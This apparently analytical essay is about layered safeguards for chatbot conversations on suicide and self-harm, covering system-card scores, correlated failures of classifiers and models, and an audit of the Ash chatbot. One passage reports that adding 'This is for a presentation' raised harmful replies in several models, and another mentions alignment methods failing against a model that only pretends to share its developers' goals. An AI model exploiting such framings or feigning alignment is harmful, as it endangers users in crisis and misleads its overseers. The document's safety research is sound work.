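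The 2026 scores are more mixed. The table, taken from the August system card, shows the share of replies that followed OpenAI's rules in simulated conversations about self-harm.

| Model | Replies that followed the rules |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, original version | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 90.1% |

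In May, OpenAI added two external measures, safety summaries and alerts to a trusted contact. The model's largest improvement came in June. The August model broke the rules three times as often as the June model, but still much less often than the March model.

The objection is stronger for sexual content. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model had become worse at avoiding prohibited sexual content, and points to safeguards elsewhere in ChatGPT meant to compensate. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on such content fell from 97.0% to 91.4%, and OpenAI again pointed to an outside safeguard. In both cases, having a guardrail probably made it easier to release a model that had regressed. A milder example is Anthropic's response to its June 2026 regression on suicide and self-harm, when it changed the system prompt first and left the fix in training for later.

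OpenAI says it tests models without guardrails to check that they meet its safety bar. A firm bar would answer the objection, because filters can't help a model pass tests that are run without them. But the company released both GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol despite significant declines in their self-harm scores, and neither system card gives a score that would have stopped the launch.

Outside pressure makes this record harder to interpret. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* notes that Google made its changes while it and OpenAI were facing lawsuits. Companies facing lawsuits and bad publicity have reason to try everything at once. The record since 2025 is good evidence that companies can advance guardrails and retraining together, but weaker evidence that they will do so under less scrutiny.

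### When a new version behaves worse

Relying only on the model is also risky because an update can undo good behavior without anyone noticing. A separate monitor can stay the same when the model changes, so if it flags twice as many bad replies the day after an update, the developer has a warning.

Tests before launch can't fully replace monitoring. OpenAI tries new models on a small share of users first, but it cautioned about GPT-5.1 that these trials give very uncertain results for sensitive conversations because bad replies are so rare. Suppose 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking, and an update raises the share of bad replies to them from 1% to 2%. In a trial with a million messages for each model, the old one would give about 5 bad replies and the new one about 10, a difference that could easily be chance. With 100 million messages each, the totals would be about 500 and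 1,000, which would clearly show the decline, but the new model would already have given about 500 more bad replies than the old one. Monitoring can shorten the time a bad version stays in use, but it can't prevent the first failures.

In April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update and recognized within about two days, from user feedback and other early signals, that it had gone wrong. The fault affected all kinds of users, and many complained. If a fault had affected only suicidal users, far fewer people could have noticed it, and the company might have learned of it from the family of a user who had died.

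Monitors can also give false reassurance. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's simulated conversations showed that GPT-5.3 Instant had become worse at handling self-harm, but its measurements of real use did not. The simulations may be harder than ordinary use, as OpenAI intends them to be. But the live measurements may also have missed the indirect messages that the new models handled badly. If so, monitoring missed the same users whom the models had failed.

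## Whether layered safeguards fail together

Safeguards have correlated failures when they miss the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent. A monitor that misses the same users as the model adds less protection than expected from its own test scores. Testing each safeguard separately shows how many cases it misses but can't show whether the safeguards miss the same ones.

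### The Swiss cheese model

The psychologist James Reason pictured an organization's defenses against accidents as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice stops most hazards but has holes. As *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes it, the holes open and close at random, and harm occurs when they all line up by chance. In a chatbot, the slices might be the model's training, a crisis classifier and an output filter.

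Suppose two layers each miss 10% of risky messages. If their errors are independent, the second layer misses 10% of what the first let through, so together they miss 1%, or 10 in every 1,000. A third independent layer with the same miss rate would reduce that to 1 in 1,000.

Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the combined miss rate only if the messages one layer misses are no harder for the next layer than any others. In crisis conversations they probably are harder. Almost any safeguard can recognize a direct statement of suicidal intent, but many would miss a student's remark that nobody would notice if she were gone.

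### How varying difficulty produces joint failures

Engineers met this problem when they had several teams write the same program separately to make critical software safer. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer, so one team's mistake does no harm unless other teams make it too. In a 1985 NASA report, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee worked out what happens when some inputs are harder than others.

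Applied to chatbots, the difficulty of a message is the chance that a safeguard of a given kind will miss it. For two safeguards of that kind:

share that both miss = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

If the two safeguards failed independently, their joint failure rate would equal the squared average. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between messages, and it can't be negative, so joint failures are at least as common as independence predicts. The joint failure rate matches that prediction only if every message is equally hard. The formula holds even if the two safeguards have nothing in common and their errors on any given message are unrelated.

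Suppose that a fifth of risky messages are hard, and that each layer misses 46% of those and 1% of the rest. Each layer still misses 10% overall:

0.2 × 0.46 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.10

But the share that both miss is:

0.2 × 0.46² + 0.8 × 0.01² ≈ 0.042

The two layers together miss about 4.2% of risky messages, more than four times the 1% expected if they failed independently. Out of 1,000 risky messages, the first layer misses 100, of which 92 are hard, and the second layer misses about 42 of those 100. A third layer with the same weakness would reduce the joint miss rate to 1.9%, compared with 0.1% if all three failed independently.

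Correlation therefore makes the second layer less useful, but that layer still catches more than half of the messages the first one misses. Correlation also changes which misses are worth reducing. If one layer caught every easy message, the joint miss rate would barely change, but if it missed half as many hard ones, the joint rate would fall to about 2.1%.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams build by different methods. What is hard for one method may then be easy for another:

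share that both miss = (average for A × average for B) + covariance of their difficulties

The covariance is positive if A and B tend to fail on the same messages, and negative if they tend to fail on different ones. In the table, the first layer is the one from the example, and only the second changes.

| Second layer | Hard messages missed | Other messages missed | Missed overall | Missed by both layers |
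|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weakness | 46% | 1% | 10% | 4.2% |
| Equally good on everything | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Opposite weakness | 1% | 12% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Less accurate, but equally so on everything | 20% | 20% | 20% | 2.0% |

Two layers together miss fewer messages when the second has the opposite weakness to the first than when their failures are independent. The last row matters more in practice, because it shows that a safeguard that misses twice as many messages as another can still be the better second layer. In that case, a developer who compared candidates only by their overall scores would choose the wrong one.

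### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. The researchers then ran every version on a million test cases.

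The programs were very reliable individually, and six never failed. But two or more failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times as often as expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programmers at different universities made some of the same mistakes. Four, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which goes wrong when the computer rounds its numbers.

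*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. The researchers counted 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently, and traced many of them to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Still, taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

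Versions written by human programmers had shown a similar benefit. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in their review of the field, *Modelling software design diversity*, that groups of three programs from the 1980s experiment were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs. An average benefit from layering therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular company's layers work well together.

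### Shared failures among alignment methods

Dung and Mai (2025) apply this reasoning to AI safety methods in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They check seven methods against seven conditions that might make a method fail, such as a model only pretending to share its developers' goals.

The three methods that take the fewest resources to use share almost all their weaknesses. One trains a model on people's ratings, one trains it on another model's ratings, and one uses a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. All three depend on good answers being easier to recognize than to produce. Six of the seven methods could also fail if a model behaved well in training but generalized incorrectly to new situations.

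Dung and Mai study catastrophic risks from highly capable systems, not chatbots' replies to people in distress. Their table records their own judgments, which they call exploratory, and a shared weakness doesn't show how often two methods would fail together. They also leave out monitoring and other measures outside training, but suggest that these are promising additional layers because they differ so much from training methods. That supports combining retraining with external guardrails, though it doesn't show that any particular guardrail misses different cases than retraining does.

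Training on people's ratings and training on a model's ratings can both go wrong when a reply is hard to judge. This is one of their shared weaknesses, and it clearly applies to crisis replies, since even clinicians often disagree about which ones are good. Using both methods is therefore not as good as using two unrelated ones.

### What crisis safeguards have in common

Indirect language is the most obvious cause of joint failures, because a classifier and a chatbot both have to infer a danger that the user has not stated. But the two don't always fail together. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues tested chatbots that mishandled some indirect questions even though the chatbots could label them correctly, so a separate classifier might have caught those questions.

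A fictional or professional framing can weaken several safeguards at once. When Stamatis and colleagues followed up prompts about suicide and self-harm with the sentence "This is for a presentation", the share of harmful replies rose for six of the seven models they tested and fell for GPT-5.2. It rose from 12.7% to 58.1% for Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 12.5% to 29.6% for DeepSeek V3, and from 0.4% to 10% for the mental health chatbot Ash. The framing might also mislead a classifier that takes the conversation into account, but the researchers tested the models without their classifiers. It should affect an output filter less if the filter checks only whether a reply contains dangerous information.

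Gradual escalation can make a filter and a model fail in the same conversation. Each message may score below the filter's threshold, while the model's safety training becomes less reliable as the chat gets longer. When a user moves from a theory about prime numbers to believing that people are following him, both layers may do worse than they did in tests of single messages.

Other joint failures come from parts that the safeguards share. Suppose that a router, a hotline banner and an alert to a parent all depend on one detector, which misses 20% of crises. All three safeguards then fail together in 20% of crises, compared with 0.8% if each had its own detector with the same miss rate and the detectors erred independently. The three safeguards do different things for the user, but they provide only one layer of protection against a missed crisis.

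*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a similar mistake in software for a satellite catalogue. Two checks that were supposed to be independent used the same set of constants, so they always gave a satellite the same status code, even when it was wrong. The researchers found the errors by consulting the catalogue's own documentation.

A chatbot's safeguards can fail together if they are all built on the same definition of risk. If a company's guide covers only suicide and self-harm, its training examples, classifier labels and tests may all leave out mania. Every layer would then miss a man who has not slept for two nights and says he is invincible, and the test results would still look good. OpenAI's early focus on acute self-harm carried this risk.

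Companies and researchers also use language models to judge other language models, sometimes from the same family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, in some cases especially those from the same provider, because a judge accepts a wrong answer it would have given itself. The study measured accuracy on questions with known answers. In a crisis, a judge that misses the same hint as the chatbot would probably mark the reply as appropriate.

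Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that would carry the same information gives:

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

In up to 28% of one study's comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only if the researchers ignored the judges' shared errors. A panel of AI judges could therefore make a retrained model look clearly safer than the old one when the evidence doesn't show that it is.

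### The audit of 20,000 Ash conversations

The best evidence on how two safeguards work together with real users comes from Stamatis and colleagues' audit of Ash, a chatbot made by Slingshot AI. The company trained Ash's conversational model on psychotherapy records and experts' annotations, and its risk classifier on messages from real use. The classifier has no access to the model's replies or internal calculations. When the classifier confirms a risk, Ash shows a banner and monitors the model's replies more closely for up to five turns.

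The researchers took random samples of conversations from two months, using only those from people who had agreed to share their data for research. A language model judge checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had not, two psychologists reviewed it, and a third settled any disagreement.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
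|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Classifier had also flagged | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Left for psychologists to review | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Psychologists confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Model had given crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |

In September, one flag in four readings was enough to send a conversation for review. This produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep up with, so in December the researchers required three flags. All three failures in September had at least three flags, which suggests that the stricter rule missed few failures that the earlier one would have caught.

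The classifier missed 80 conversations in which the psychologists confirmed a risk, and the model gave crisis resources in 77 of them, including some in which the user wrote in a private code. The model's replies were a real backup, because without them none of those 80 users would have received crisis resources from Ash in that conversation. The model failed in 3 of the 80, or 3.8%, with a margin of error from about 1% to 11%. Stamatis and colleagues emphasize a much lower figure, 3 in 800, but the psychologists found no risk in 264 of those 800 conversations.

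The audit can't show whether the two safeguards' failures are correlated. The model gave no resources in 3 of the 80 conversations that the classifier missed, but Stamatis and colleagues do not report how often it gave none in the conversations that the classifier caught. Suppose that all 456 of those conversations involved a real risk. If the model gave no resources in 17 of them, its failure rate would be about the same in both groups, and there would be no sign of correlation. If it failed in only 2, its failure rate would be more than eight times as high in the conversations the classifier missed. If it failed in 46, its failure rate would be lower in the conversations the classifier missed. The reported result is compatible with all three possibilities.

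Slingshot AI could largely settle this by having psychologists read a random sample of the 456 conversations. They would have to decide whether each one called for crisis resources, because the classifier can also flag someone who mentions having been suicidal long ago.

The audit may also have missed some joint failures, because psychologists normally saw only what the judge had flagged. To check, the researchers had psychologists review 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing what the judge or classifier had decided. They found a risk in six. The judge had flagged all six, and the model had given crisis resources in each. This is reassuring but weak evidence, since a model that failed to give resources in a third of risky conversations would still give them in all six about 9% of the time.

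The researchers had a stake in the result, since most of them work for Slingshot AI. They measured only whether Ash provided a hotline or similar resource, not the quality of the rest of the reply, so Ash would have succeeded even if it gave a number and then withdrew. All three failures involved self-harm rather than suicide risk. In one, the user ended with an ambiguous abbreviation. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no number. In the third, the user later wrote that the urge to self-harm had gone away after the conversation.

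Stamatis and colleagues warn that judging replies by hotline text alone can mislead. They did not audit conversations for delusions or mania, so their result doesn't show whether Ash's model would back up its classifier in those cases.

### Making the layers differ, and what it costs

Giving the layers different information is probably the most reliable way to keep them from failing together. Aircraft designers do this with instruments that measure speed or altitude by different physical principles. In a chatbot, one safeguard could read the latest message, another the whole conversation and a third only the reply. Checking the whole conversation takes the most computing time and requires the company to process more private material.

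A developer can also build the second layer to catch what the first one misses. Training it on messages that the first layer flagged would defeat that purpose, because the examples would leave out the messages the first layer missed. To find those, the developer would need clinicians to read many conversations that no safeguard had flagged. Ash's random check of 600 such conversations found six with a risk.

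There is little good evidence that a classifier bought from another company would make different errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI judge and found that they tended to make the same mistakes, but it tested only two judges of the other kind, neither on crisis conversations. Using an outside service may also mean sending another company some of the most sensitive messages a person writes.

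Separate detectors for the banner, router and alert would keep one miss from disabling all three, but would raise more false alarms. If a filter as accurate as Verily's screened a million ChatGPT messages, a second such filter could catch at most the 5 crises the first missed, and might double the roughly 8,000 false alarms. The second filter would help more if real users' messages are less direct than Verily's test messages, provided that its weakness differed from the first filter's.

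Daily time caps and training against flattery are also useful layers, because neither depends on recognizing a crisis. But time caps restrict people who are in no danger, and retraining can change replies that users liked.

Different teams could write the definitions of risk for training and for testing, so that a risk overlooked by one team would not automatically be overlooked by the other. However, Littlewood and colleagues note that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defense against mistakes in the requirements. Similarly, a chatbot company whose filter team can't talk to its training team may take longer to fix a failure that either team has found. A less drastic option is to let the teams share their findings but have clinicians from outside both teams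 write the final test.

Developers should measure how much the extra layer helps, whichever method they choose. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) divides the improvement a system achieves by the improvement expected if failures were independent, a measure that would also suit chatbots. In the example with hard messages, independent failures would have let a second layer reduce misses from 10% to 1%, but it reduced them only to 4.2%, which is 64% of the expected improvement. To calculate this for a real product, a developer needs a sample of crises that clinicians found without the safeguards' help and a record of what each safeguard did in each crisis.
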